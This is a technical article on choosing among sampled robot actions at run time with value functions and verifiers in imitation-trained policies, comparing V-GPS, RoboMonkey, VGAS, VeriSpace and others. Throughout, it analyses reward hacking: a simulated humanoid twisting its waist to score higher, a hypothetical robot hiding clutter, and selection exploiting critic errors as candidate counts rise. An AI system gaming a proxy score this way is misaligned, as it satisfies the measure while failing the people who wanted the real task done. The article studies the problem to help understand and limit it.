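# Selecting actions at run time in imitation-trained robots: value functions, verifiers and proxy exploitation

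## Imitation-trained robot policies and selection at run time

Run-time action selection is a way to improve a robot's behaviour without retraining it. A robot's policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Ordinarily the policy produces one action and the robot carries it out. Under run-time selection, the policy produces several candidate actions for the same moment, a second program scores each one, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest score. The policy's weights, the numbers that make up the network, don't change. Researchers also call the method test-time steering, test-time scaling or best-of-N sampling, and much of their work on it concerns policies that learned by imitating people.

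### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a robot from recordings of someone doing the task. These recordings often come from teleoperation, in which an operator moves a control device, the robot arm follows, and the system logs camera images and commands. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, applies ordinary supervised learning to these recordings, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. Each training example is a pair (x, u), where x is the robot's state and u is the action the demonstrator took in that state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The engineer collects the pairs, then chooses a model π with adjustable parameters and a loss L that measures how far the model's action is from the demonstrated one. The engineer then adjusts the parameters to minimise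 the average of L(π(x), u) over the recorded pairs.

The loss measures only the distance between two actions and has no term for the task. If the demonstrator was opening a drawer, for example, the loss does not measure whether the drawer opened.

A policy can match the demonstrations closely and still fail when deployed. Gammelli and colleagues describe the main difficulty, covariate shift. The policy makes a small error, which puts the robot in a state slightly unlike the recorded ones. The next error is larger, and the robot drifts into situations for which it has no examples. Demonstrations help little there because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, experts seldom record the failures and recoveries that a deployed policy runs into.

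A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large imitation policy. Its builders take a network already trained on images and text and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open-source example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 recorded episodes. A VLA model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs motor commands. In *VeriSpace* (2026), each command consists of seven numbers. Six specify how the gripper should move and turn, and the seventh specifies whether it should open or close.

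Many of these models produce an action chunk, a short run of commands, each time the robot queries them. The robot executes all of the chunk or its first few steps, takes new pictures, and queries the model again. This process, called replanning, makes the control closed-loop because each new chunk starts from where the arm actually is rather than where the last chunk should have left it. The replanning interval varies between systems. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the simulated robot replanned every five control steps.

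### Several answers for one scene

People do not perform a task the same way every time, which is a problem for a policy that can output only one action per scene. Suppose a mug stands in front of a drawer. Half the demonstrators reach around it 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. If training uses squared error, the average loss for passing the mug at an offset of u centimetres is ½(u + 10)² + ½(u − 10)², which simplifies to u² + 100. This is smallest at u = 0, so the policy with the lowest loss moves the arm straight into the mug.

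A policy that represents a distribution over actions and samples from it avoids this, because it goes left on some draws and right on others. π0 and π0.5, two VLA models from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, which starts with a vector of random noise and transforms it step by step into an action chunk. For the same images and instruction, different noise gives a different chunk. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates its candidates this way and reuses the computation that processes the images and instruction, since it is the same for every candidate.

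*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that deployed policies still commonly draw one chunk and execute it. This is somewhat risky, because a policy that copies its data well also copies the data's faults. Even careful human operators sometimes fail. *Physical AI* reports that teleoperated attempts succeeded 82% of the time in AutoRT, a project that collected robot data in unfamiliar surroundings. Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) add in *Steering Your Generalists* that keeping only the best examples gets harder as a dataset grows, and that good data from one robot body may not suit another.

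Nakamoto and colleagues also examined how Octo, an open-source policy trained on a large pool of robot datasets, fails on a real arm. When the task was to put a slippery plastic pepper in a pot, the gripper often closed at a poor point and the pepper fell out on the way. A soft mushroom was easier to grasp, but the robot tended to release it before reaching the cloth. With a piece of toy sushi, the gripper held on too long, the arm drifted, and the sushi landed outside the pot. Averaged over six tasks, the policy succeeded 24% of the time. These are failures of precision and timing in a type of policy that otherwise generalises well across objects and instructions. The policy's action distribution therefore plausibly also contains a slightly better grasp or a slightly later release, which another draw would have produced.

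Sampled action chunks differ more at some moments than at others. Park and colleagues sampled several chunks at each state and measured the spread of the model's internal representations of them. While the arm moves through free space, the candidates are nearly identical, and it hardly matters which one the robot executes. They diverge just before a grasp or a placement. In 500 episodes of LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, states with a wide spread were rare and came in short stretches. Park and colleagues trained a scorer with extra weight on those states, and it raised task success by up to 13.6% over executing a single sample. However, the spread only measures how much the candidates differ, and it can be wide even when none of them is good.

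### One selection step

In a hypothetical example, a robot faces a cabinet with three drawers and is given the instruction "open the middle drawer". The policy receives the camera observation and the instruction, and the robot's software draws N = 5 chunks from the policy. Two would bring the gripper squarely onto the middle handle, one would catch the handle at its end, one would close the gripper too early, and one would veer towards the top drawer.

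A verifier then scores each of the five chunks. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. Here the context is the camera images and the instruction, and the candidate is one chunk. The verifier may be a simulator, a set of rules or a trained network; Nakamoto and colleagues use a learned value function, which estimates future reward. Suppose the chunks score 0.71, 0.64, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.18. The robot executes the chunk that scored 0.71 and discards the other four. After five control steps the gripper is closer to the handle, the cameras take new pictures, and the software draws and scores five new chunks. This repeats until the drawer is open or time runs out.

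An episode in the experiments of Khattar and colleagues lasts at most 200 control steps. The verifier selects a new chunk every five steps, so it makes up to 40 selections per episode. At the largest setting, N = 75, this means scoring up to 3,000 chunks. Any consistent fault in the scores can therefore affect the robot's actions many times in a single episode.

Designs differ in how they generate candidates. In *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026), the robot draws eight chunks at each replanning point. It draws the first with the policy's usual noise and the other seven with noise whose standard deviation is 1.2 times as large, so that the set is more varied but always includes one ordinary draw. The system in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) also varies the instruction. It draws chunks under several rewordings, keeps the rewording whose chunks score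 highest on average, and executes the best of those chunks.

For selection to work in any design, the candidates must include one that would succeed, and the scoring rule must identify it. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separates these two requirements. If each draw would succeed with probability p, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.2 and N = 8, this is about 83%. A scoring rule that always identified a successful candidate when there was one would raise the robot's chance of success at that moment from 20% to 83%, while ranking the candidates at random would leave it at 20%. If p is zero, no scoring rule helps, however many candidates the policy supplies. The 83% is optimistic because draws from one policy in one scene tend to fail in the same ways.

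A scorer can also do worse than random if its mistakes favour bad candidates, a possibility the arithmetic leaves out. Reinforcement learning has a long record of trouble with flawed scores, which makes it a relevant comparison.

### Rewards, proxies and the pure imitator

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. It tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

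A reward's designer may want a clean house, but a program cannot compute "a clean house", so the designer picks something it can compute, such as how little clutter a camera sees. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) calls any such quantity a proxy, meaning a computable number that steers or judges learning in place of the physical result somebody wants. Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for little visible clutter might push everything under the table. Training improves the reward as the programmer wrote it, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from the designer's intent.

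Bora met a case of this while training a simulated humanoid to walk over rough ground. He had removed the reward's penalty on twisting at the waist because it came from a configuration for a robot with a different build. The trained humanoid then walked with its waist turned 45 degrees, as far as the joint allowed, on every step. It logged a higher reward than the corrected version he trained later (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). Anyone judging by the logs alone would have kept the twisted version, though the case is mild because the reward had only left something out.

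Researchers call this kind of outcome reward hacking. One would expect a pure imitator to avoid it, because imitation learning uses no reward function that the policy could exploit. Gammelli and colleagues give as one motive for learning from demonstrations that reward functions are hard to design and that optimisation can exploit them in unintended ways.

This expectation needs qualifying, because the imitation loss is itself a proxy by Bora's definition. It measures closeness to recorded actions rather than success at the task, and covariate shift shows that a policy can have a low loss on the recorded states and still fail badly. But on those states the loss is smallest when the robot acts as the demonstrators did, so training harder on it brings the robot's behaviour closer to theirs. Maximising a reward, by contrast, may lead the robot to states that no demonstrator reached. The imitation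 loss is also used only in training, so a robot that executes a single sample from the finished policy is not maximising any objective.

Run-time selection may give the system a score to exploit, which imitation training alone does not. At every replanning step, a scorer rates the candidate actions using a proxy for success, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay fixed, and the candidates still come from a policy that learned from people, or from a somewhat broader version of it, which limits how strange the chosen action can be.

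## Re-ranking actions with a learned value function

In 2024, Nakamoto and colleagues introduced Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS), which learns a value function from recorded demonstrations and uses it at run time to score and choose among actions sampled from an already trained generalist policy. V-GPS needs only the samples, so it also works when the policy's weights are unavailable. The same 25.6-million-parameter network was used with five policies, including Octo and OpenVLA. Nakamoto and colleagues say they were the first to use run-time sampling to improve generalist policies on real robots.

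### Training the value function

V-GPS relies on offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without new trials on the robot. This method needs rewards, which demonstration datasets don't contain, so Nakamoto and colleagues gave a success reward to the last three steps of every demonstration and not to the earlier ones. They describe the labels as 1 and 0 but trained with 0 and −1, which worked better. They labeled two collections this way, Bridge V2 (45,000 demonstrations from 24 environments) and Fractal (130,000 episodes recorded on Google's robot).

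The value function in V-GPS, also called a critic, is a network Q_θ(s, a, l) that takes the camera image s, a single action a rather than a chunk, and the instruction l. It outputs one number, an estimate of the total future reward, with each reward multiplied by 0.98 for every step it lies in the future.

The training method is calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which adjusts the weights θ to minimise

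J(θ) = α · ( E[max(Q_θ(s, a_π, l), Q^μ(s, a_π, l))] − E[Q_θ(s, a_D, l)] ) + ½ · E[(Q_θ(s, a_D, l) − y)²]

E is an average over the dataset, a_D is the action the demonstrator took, and a_π is an action drawn from a small auxiliary policy trained alongside the critic. The target y is r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′, l), the reward for this step plus the discounted score of the next action, where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The squared term pulls each score towards its target. Repeated updates over the dataset carry the reward at the end of a demonstration back to the actions that led to it.

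The conservative term, which is multiplied by α, lowers the scores of the auxiliary policy's actions and raises the scores of demonstrated ones. Without it, nothing in the data would correct an overestimated score for an action no demonstrator took.

The maximum inside the term limits this pessimism. Q^μ is the value of a reference policy, normally the one that generated the recorded data, and the penalty stops once a score has fallen to that level. If Q^μ is −20, for example, the term pushes down the score of an unfamiliar action at −12 but does not penalize one at −25. Nakamoto and colleagues chose Cal-QL because a single critic had to rank actions from several policies, and some of those actions would inevitably differ from the critic's training data.

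Nakamoto and colleagues tried the auxiliary policy as a controller on two simulated tasks. It never succeeded because it kept commanding the gripper to open, so the candidate actions have to come from the generalist policy.

### What the score stands for

With rewards of −1 and 0, a high score means roughly that the robot is close in time to where demonstrations of this instruction stop. If a demonstration has n steps to go before its last three, the discounted sum of its remaining rewards is −(1 − 0.98ⁿ)/0.02. This is about −9 when n = 10 and about −28 when n = 40, and it approaches −50 as n grows. Bridge V2 runs at five steps per second, so ten steps take two seconds.

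A high score from the critic usually coincides with success, but not always. The label depends on a step's position in the recording, and nobody checked whether the task was completed, for example whether the pepper was in the pot. A failed demonstration therefore earns the same final reward as a successful one. The score also favours speed, since every extra step lowers it. As written, the objective never pairs a recording with an instruction other than its own, so the critic isn't directly trained to give a low score to a good movement towards the wrong object.

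A delay of two steps changes the score by 1.6 when ten steps remain, but by less than 0.3 when a hundred remain. Early in a long task, a small error in the critic can therefore outweigh the real difference between two candidate actions.

### Sampling and choosing

Once the critic has scored the N sampled actions, the robot can execute the best one or sample one with probabilities based on the scores, a method called soft best-of-N. The probability of choosing action i is proportional to exp(Q_i/β), where Q_i is its score and β is the temperature. If three candidates score −20, −21 and −23, their probabilities at β = 1 are about 71%, 26% and 4%. At β = 0.1 the first is chosen almost every time, and as β goes to zero the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. Nakamoto and colleagues present β as a way to balance trust in the policy against trust in the critic.

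The experiments on the real arm sampled N = 50 candidate actions at each step and always executed the one the value function ranked highest. This raised the computing time per step from 0.075 to 0.120 seconds, still within the 0.2 seconds between commands. OpenVLA was slower because its software could not yet sample in batches, so the model had to run once for each candidate.

### Results on real and simulated arms

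The real-robot test covered six tasks on a WidowX arm, with 20 trials per task and the objects in new positions each time. Average success rose from 0.24 to 0.44 (from 29 to 53 successes in 120 trials). The gains are consistent with correcting the grip and timing failures that Octo had shown on its own. Success at putting the mushroom on the cloth doubled from 0.35 to 0.70, apparently because the critic gave higher scores to actions that kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth. Success at putting the sushi in the pot rose from 0.10 to 0.30, but success on the sweet potato task rose only from 0.30 to 0.35, which is one extra success.

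The simulated results are more modest. In SIMPLER, a simulator built to reproduce real-robot evaluations, the average success rate over six tasks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for Octo-small and from 0.24 to 0.27 for OpenVLA. Of the 30 combinations of policy and task, 20 improved, five stayed the same and five got worse. Octo-small fell from 0.52 to 0.46 at putting a spoon on a towel, and Octo-base fell from 0.29 to 0.24 at picking up a can. Each of these four rates comes from 300 trials, but a drop of 0.06 could still be chance. OpenVLA's drop from 0.06 to 0.04 on the carrot task is a difference of one trial out of 50.

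Most of Octo-small's gain comes from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, which requires the arm to lift a slippery object over a wall. Octo-small improved from 0.49 to 0.84 on that task, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 on average across the other five. The simulated figures are also somewhat inflated, because Nakamoto and colleagues tried six combinations of N and β for each policy and reported the best. The paper describes no such selection for the real-robot result, which makes it the stronger evidence.

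The eggplant task also included two controls. Choosing at random among Octo-small's samples left the success rate at 0.49, so drawing more samples did not help without the ranking. Ranking actions from a random policy gave a success rate of 0.00.

Fine-tuning did worse than re-ranking with V-GPS. On the four simulated WidowX tasks, Octo-small averaged 0.30 unmodified, 0.22 after further training on Bridge data and 0.38 with V-GPS. Octo had already been trained on the Bridge data, so this comparison is only weak evidence about fine-tuning on new demonstrations.

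### More candidates

An appendix to the V-GPS paper varies the number of candidate actions on two simulated tasks and compares Cal-QL with a critic from implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL computes its training losses only on recorded actions and has no term that lowers the scores of unfamiliar ones. The table gives Octo-small's success rates.

| Candidates (N) | Eggplant, IQL | Eggplant, Cal-QL | Can, IQL | Can, Cal-QL |
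|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

With the IQL critic, success on the eggplant task peaks at ten candidates and then falls steadily to 0.35 at N = 100, below the 0.49 from choosing at random. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the decline to exploitation of the value function. They report success rates but not the critic's scores, so this is an inference. It is reasonable because adding candidates in a given scene cannot lower the best score, yet success fell.

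Performance degrades less with Cal-QL than with IQL as N grows. With Cal-QL, success on the eggplant task rises to 0.84 at N = 50, then falls to 0.63 at N = 100. Success at picking up the can shows no clear trend with either critic. Cal-QL's conservative term could plausibly explain the difference between the critics, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the Cal-QL critic trained for a million steps and the IQL critic for 200,000.

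IQL can also outperform Cal-QL. OpenVLA's average success rate over the six simulated tasks was 0.31 with the IQL critic and 0.27 with the Cal-QL critic, mostly because its success rate on the eggplant task was 0.54 with IQL and 0.20 with Cal-QL. A critic that misleads one policy when there are many candidate actions may still suit another policy, and a single test on Octo-small doesn't show how many candidates are safe in general.

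### Forerunners in offline reinforcement learning

Sampling actions from an imitator and ranking them by Q is older than VLA models. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VGAS*, treat BCQ (Fujimoto and colleagues, 2019) as the standard example. BCQ trains a generative model to reproduce the kinds of action found in the dataset. In each state, it samples candidates from that model and takes the one with the highest Q. SfBC and IDQL, both from 2023, work the same way but use more expressive generative models, such as IDQL's diffusion policy. Nakamoto and colleagues credit this earlier work with showing that ranking low-level actions is effective on D4RL, a set of simulated tasks. V-GPS applied the idea to large, varied datasets from real robots.

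These methods sampled actions because maximising over all possible actions goes wrong on fixed data. Ordinary Q-learning computes its target from the highest-scoring action in the next state. If the maximum covers every action the motors could perform, the highest-scoring one may well be absent from the recordings, and the network's score for it is then a guess. If that guess is too high, the target is too high as well, and training spreads the error back to earlier states. A robot learning by trial and error would eventually try the overrated action and lower its score when it failed, but an offline learner cannot make that correction because it learns only from the recordings.

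Sampling the candidates from a cloned policy keeps the highest-valued one similar to the recorded actions, which the critic learned from. It also limits the number of actions to compare, which is necessary because an action made of seven continuous numbers has infinitely many possible values.

The zero success rate with random candidates in V-GPS is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't prove it, because a handful of random actions may not include a good one.

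### Scoring partly denoised actions

V-GPS scores an action after the policy has finished generating it. *FM-Steer* (2026) scores candidate actions earlier, while they still contain some random noise. It appears to be a later version of *Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025); the two report identical success rates on the Google robot tasks.

The policy is a flow-matching model that takes ten denoising steps per chunk. Song and colleagues generate five candidates for the same scene and stop denoising each at a different point. One runs to completion and the others stop progressively earlier, so most retain some noise. A value head attached to the policy's vision-language network scores all five. They train it as in V-GPS, with a reward on the last three steps and the Cal-QL objective.

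The highest-scoring chunk then goes to a small second network, which removes the remaining noise 15 actions at a time using newer camera images. The large model proposes chunks about four times per second, and the small one outputs 90 actions per second. This speed is a large part of the appeal, but the robot executes a revised version of the chunk the critic scored, so the critic never scores the exact movement the arm makes.

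*Hume* scored 98.6% on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 94.2% for π0. Song and colleagues also report 72.6% on simulated WidowX tasks, compared with 40.1% for π0, but those averages count successful grasps as well as completed tasks. For completed tasks alone, the averages are about 61% and 27%.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of selection, because *Hume* also adds the second network. A fairer test keeps that network and removes the extra candidates. With a single candidate, success on LIBERO drops from 98.6% to 93.8%, and completed WidowX tasks drop from 61% to about 53%. Song and colleagues report a much larger loss on real robots, averaging 37 points. Choosing at random among the five candidates lowers LIBERO success further, to 84.9%, presumably because some candidates are too noisy to be repaired. Most of the loss from random choice therefore comes from the unusual candidate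 set, so that test overstates what the critic contributes.

In the supplement to *FM-Steer*, maps of the critic's scores show the demonstrators' actions in high-scoring regions, though not at the very top. *FM-Steer* interprets this as a sign that the critic has not simply memorised those actions. It also means that the critic scores some other actions higher than the demonstrators', and the maps cannot show whether those actions are better or are errors.

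The supplement also claims, with example episodes, that selection helps the robot recover after a missed grasp, when π0 tends to get stuck. This is plausible because a wider set of candidates may include a way to recover. But the supplement notes that such states are missing from the training data, and the critic also learned from demonstrations, so it has to extrapolate in the states where its help would matter most. Song and colleagues list as one limitation that the estimated value is not well aligned with semantics.

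### Choosing chunks after five demonstrations

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA, a VLA model with half a billion parameters, on only five demonstrations per task and then moved the objects. The policy usually still headed for the right object, but its action chunks scattered around the correct movement and many missed slightly. Their method, VGAS, samples eight chunks, scores each as a whole with a critic trained on the same demonstrations, and executes the first 20 actions of the highest-scoring chunk.

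The training target in VGAS anticipates the selection. If R is the reward collected during a chunk of h actions, the target for that chunk is

y = R + γʰ · max(Q̄(s′, A₁), …, Q̄(s′, A_N))

where A₁ to A_N are chunks sampled from the policy in the next state s′. The critic thus estimates what will happen if the robot goes on choosing the best of N, rather than what the policy would do unaided. The rule comes from an earlier method called EMaQ. With N = 1 it values the policy as it is, and as N grows it approaches the value of the best behaviour the policy could ever produce. This holds when the critic is exact. With an inexact critic, the same maximum also picks up overestimates.

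Xu and colleagues first trained a plain critic on action chunks, and selecting with it lowered average success on LIBERO from 39.8% to 37.9%. They attributed the drop to the critic overrating some near misses, which best-of-N then selected, causing the arm to drift into unfamiliar states. Five demonstrations leave plenty of room for such errors. Adding the penalty from conservative Q-learning raised success to 42.2%, but they argue that it lowers all the candidates' scores together and flattens the differences that ranking depends on. This penalty lacks Cal-QL's lower limit, so the criticism may apply less to V-GPS.

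VGAS instead trains the critic to score candidates lower the further they lie from the demonstration. For a chunk Â that differs from the demonstrated chunk A, the critic learns to output roughly y − β‖Â − A‖², where β sets how steeply the score falls with distance and is not a sampling temperature. Errors in the gripper's position count five times as much as errors in its rotation or opening. Another loss trains the critic to reproduce the differences in score between pairs of candidates.

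Success rose to 49.0% with this distance term, while the same architecture without it reached 36.4%, again below the policy on its own. When the distance term was kept but the loss that ties the critic to future reward was removed, success fell only to 45.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring closeness to what a demonstrator would do.

The VGAS score is therefore a different proxy from the V-GPS score, even though both come from a network called Q. It estimates progress towards the end of a demonstration, but also depends heavily on how closely an action matches the demonstrated ones. Near a demonstrated state, a candidate that solves the task by another route would score badly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that distance is an imperfect proxy for success, but defend it as a practical signal when data are this scarce.

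They also prove that, in a demonstrated state, the best score among any number of candidates cannot exceed y + ε, where ε is the most by which the critic overshoots its intended surface on any candidate. They assume that such an ε exists and is small, but do not give its value for the new scenes where the robot has to act.

On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, success rose from 52.0% with one candidate to 60.2% with four, 60.6% with eight and 61.2% with sixteen, the most Xu and colleagues tried. Nearly all the gain came with the first four candidates. Sixteen is few compared with the V-GPS test, however, where performance with the Cal-QL critic was still improving at 50 candidates and fell only at 100. The advantage over the unaided policy also shrinks as demonstrations increase from five to thirty per task, because the policy becomes more precise. Xu and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation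 and leave tests on real robots to future work.

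## Verifiers and what their scores measure

The VGAS critic combines future reward with closeness to a demonstrated action, while some verifiers learn to score only closeness. Others score candidates by the outcomes of earlier attempts, by a path drawn on the camera image, or by the policy's own confidence. These scores are all proxies for success, and each can fail in a different way because best-of-N selects for whatever the score measures.

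Ideally, a verifier's score would predict whether the robot will complete the task, but success or failure only becomes clear at the end of an attempt. In *No Free Checker*, their survey of robot verifiers, Wan and colleagues conclude that verdicts become less informative about the task as they become easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent. For example, a demonstration gives an action to compare with at every recorded step, whereas a whole attempt gives a single verdict of success or failure.

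### Closeness to a demonstrated action

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, trained a verifier to rank single actions by how close they are to a demonstrator's action. They generated the training data from Bridge V2, one of the two datasets used to train V-GPS. For each recorded state, they sampled actions from an existing policy, clustered them, and kept one representative of each cluster. They then compared the representatives in pairs, preferring the one with the lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the demonstrated action. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the two actions' corresponding numbers. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling.

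The label depends only on how close a candidate is to the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm towards a cup, a candidate that moves it 1.7 cm beats one that moves it 2.6 cm, even if both would lead to a good grasp.

For the verifier, Kwok and colleagues took LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score R. The input is a camera image, the instruction and one action. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

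−log σ(R(a_W) − R(a_L) − α(Δ* − Δ̂)²)

where a_W is the winner, a_L is the loser and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Without the α term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from pairwise preferences, and it pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Δ* is the size of the difference between the two actions' errors, and Δ̂ is the size of the difference between their scores. The α term therefore encourages a large gap in score where there is a large gap in error. On 10,000 pairs of clearly different actions, it raised the verifier's precision from 0.81 to 0.84, which still leaves about one in six positive verdicts wrong.

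Kwok and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the RMSE directly. The two versions performed about equally well in familiar settings. With unseen instructions and environments, the version trained on comparisons selected actions with 6% less error when choosing among 64 candidates.

### Making candidates cheaply

Drawing every candidate from a large policy is slow, so RoboMonkey draws only a few and uses them to generate more. On the real arm, it sampled five actions from OpenVLA, fitted a Gaussian to the six numbers that describe the gripper's movement and rotation, and drew 16 new candidates from it. All 16 shared one gripper command, open or closed, chosen by majority vote among the five sampled actions. Sampling and scoring took about 0.65 seconds, 41% less than drawing all 16 from the policy. That still allows only about 1.5 actions per second, which Kwok and colleagues acknowledge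 may be too slow for tasks that need high-frequency control.

Because every candidate has the same gripper command, the verifier can adjust where the gripper goes but not when it opens or closes. Some of the gains from V-GPS, such as on the mushroom task, apparently came from the timing of the gripper.

The Gaussian can also produce actions that the policy would rarely choose. In the earlier example of a mug in front of a drawer, suppose three of the five samples pass 10 cm to the left of the mug and two pass 10 cm to the right. The fitted Gaussian is centred 2 cm to the left of the mug's middle, and more than a third of its draws pass within 5 cm of the middle. The verifier then has to reject collisions that the policy had learned to avoid. This matters much less when the samples lie close together, as they do for most of a task.

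### RoboMonkey's results

On four simulated tasks in SIMPLER, RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's average success rate by 9 points to 47.5%. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of candidates and reported the best result for each task. On a real WidowX arm, with unfamiliar objects and instructions, they used a fixed setting and ran ten trials on each of four tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 35% of trials on its own, 30% with V-GPS and 60% with RoboMonkey. The comparison with V-GPS is not quite even, because V-GPS chose at random among ten candidates, weighted by score, whereas in the V-GPS paper's real-robot test it always executed the highest-scoring of 50.

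The verifier also adapted to another robot setup. After fine-tuning on LIBERO-Long, it raised OpenVLA's success rate there from 49.8% to 56.5%. Success rose on eight of the ten tasks and stayed the same on the other two. Training the verifier on more comparisons raised average success in SIMPLER from 37.5% to 46.3%.

*VeriSpace* later found a smaller benefit when it compared several verifiers on the same four SIMPLER tasks, giving each verifier eight candidates. RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 37.0% to 40.5%, but success at putting a carrot on a plate fell from 22% to 12%. With π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions as a sequence of tokens, the average rose from 57.0% to 58.5%, but success at block stacking fell from 28% to 20%. These drops are five and four successes out of 50, so either could be chance.

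### What the curves for RoboMonkey measure

Kwok and colleagues plotted two sets of curves against the number of candidates, and both show action error rather than task success. For the first they took 1,000 recorded states, generated 10,000 actions for each, and assumed a perfect verifier that always picks the action closest to the demonstrator's. The error e fell roughly as a power law in the number of samples k,

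log e ≈ log a + b · log k

where a and b are fitted constants. For OpenVLA, 10,000 samples reduced the error by 59.3%. If that is relative to a single sample, b is about −0.1, and each doubling of the candidates removes about 6.5% of the remaining error.

These curves show the most that selection from these candidates could achieve by this measure. A perfect verifier of this kind is given the demonstrated action, which a deployed robot does not have. With such a verifier, choosing from a little over 100 uniformly random actions beat OpenVLA's normal output.

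The second set of curves shows results for real verifiers with up to 64 candidates. RoboMonkey's error kept falling and ended 21% below that of greedy decoding, in which the policy outputs its most likely action. The V-GPS critic reduced error by only 6%, and its error rose with more than eight candidates. Kwok and colleagues attribute the rise to exploitation of the V-GPS value function and describe RoboMonkey as robust to reward hacking.

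The test doesn't fully support that claim. RoboMonkey learned to predict how close an action is to the demonstrated one, and the test measures the same thing. It can show whether selection exploits errors in the network's estimate, and there was little sign of that with up to 64 candidates, but it can't detect cases where the closest action isn't the most successful one. The test states also came from the same pool of recordings as the training comparisons.

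The measure is also somewhat unfair to V-GPS, because it penalizes the critic for choosing good actions that differ from the demonstrator's. In Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments, success on the eggplant task was still rising at 50 candidates, though with Octo-small rather than OpenVLA. Action error could therefore plausibly start rising at a quite different number of candidates from the one at which task success starts falling. Kwok and colleagues do not plot success against the number of candidates, so where RoboMonkey's success would level off or fall is unknown.

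### The same labels with depth and written reasoning

RoVer, like RoboMonkey, is a 2025 verifier built on a pretrained vision-language model. *VeriSpace* attributes the limited gains of both to a lack of three-dimensional information. Two actions that look almost the same in a flat image may differ in whether the gripper clears an edge or hits it. VeriSpace therefore uses a depth map to compute the three-dimensional position of each point in the image and adds these positions to the visual features.

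The network also writes out its reasoning before it scores a candidate. It first locates the objects that matter for the task. Then it describes where they are relative to each other and to the gripper, and how they should be arranged when the task is complete. Finally, it states the direction the gripper should move and gives a score. Other models, including one that estimates depth and one that describes spatial relations, generated the example texts for this training.

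The paper presents the score as a judgement of spatial validity and progress towards the goal. According to its appendix, the ranking labels follow the same rule as RoboMonkey's, in which the action with the lower RMSE from the demonstrated action wins each pair. The prompt also mentions collision risk and human preferences, but the ranking labels measure neither. Depth and reasoning give the network better evidence, but it still learns to rank actions by how close they are to the demonstrated one.

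With eight candidates, VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's average success rate in SIMPLER from 37.0% to 55.0%, and its success at stacking cubes from 28% to 62%. The average fell to 42.0% without the depth information and to 48.5% without the written reasoning. RoboMonkey uses a base model of the same size and the same kind of ranking label, so much of its shortfall here probably came from estimating closeness poorly. Closeness seems to be an adequate target with eight candidates.

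With the stronger π0-FAST, the gain in SIMPLER was only 3.5 points. On a real Franka arm, the same policy improved from about 57% to 72% on average over six tasks, with 50 trials for each. On the drawer task, which was not in the training data, it improved from 54% to 76%.

This is one of the few verifiers for which task success has been reported at several numbers of candidates. Success in SIMPLER rose from 37.0% with one candidate to 55.0% with eight, then only to 56.0% with 32. It levelled off without falling, but no more than 32 candidates were tested.

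### Outcomes of earlier attempts

A verifier can also learn from whether the robot succeeded. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a small network called HDH, for Hindsight Decision Model with History, which does this for π0.5. The policy first attempts each simulated task 100 times, executing one sampled chunk at each query. Each attempt ends in success or failure, and every chunk in it receives that outcome as its label. HDH then learns to estimate

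Q(x, U) = P(success | x, U, base policy afterwards)

where U is the chunk the robot executes and x is the situation, including camera images, joint positions and up to three earlier chunks with their observations. Unlike V-GPS, which rewards the end of every recording, this method takes into account whether the attempt worked. On the real robot, an operator judged the outcome, and an attempt that needed human intervention counted as a failure.

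The label is close to what people want, but it is weak evidence about any particular action. If the robot grasps a cube well and drops it ten seconds later, the good grasp is labelled "failure". The policy also executes only one chunk in each situation, so the data don't include the outcomes of alternatives. HDH could predict success quite well just by detecting which attempts are going badly, but that wouldn't help it choose between candidates, since they all start from the same situation. The ranking depends on the smaller part of the score that varies with the action, and 80 training attempts per task provide limited evidence about that part.

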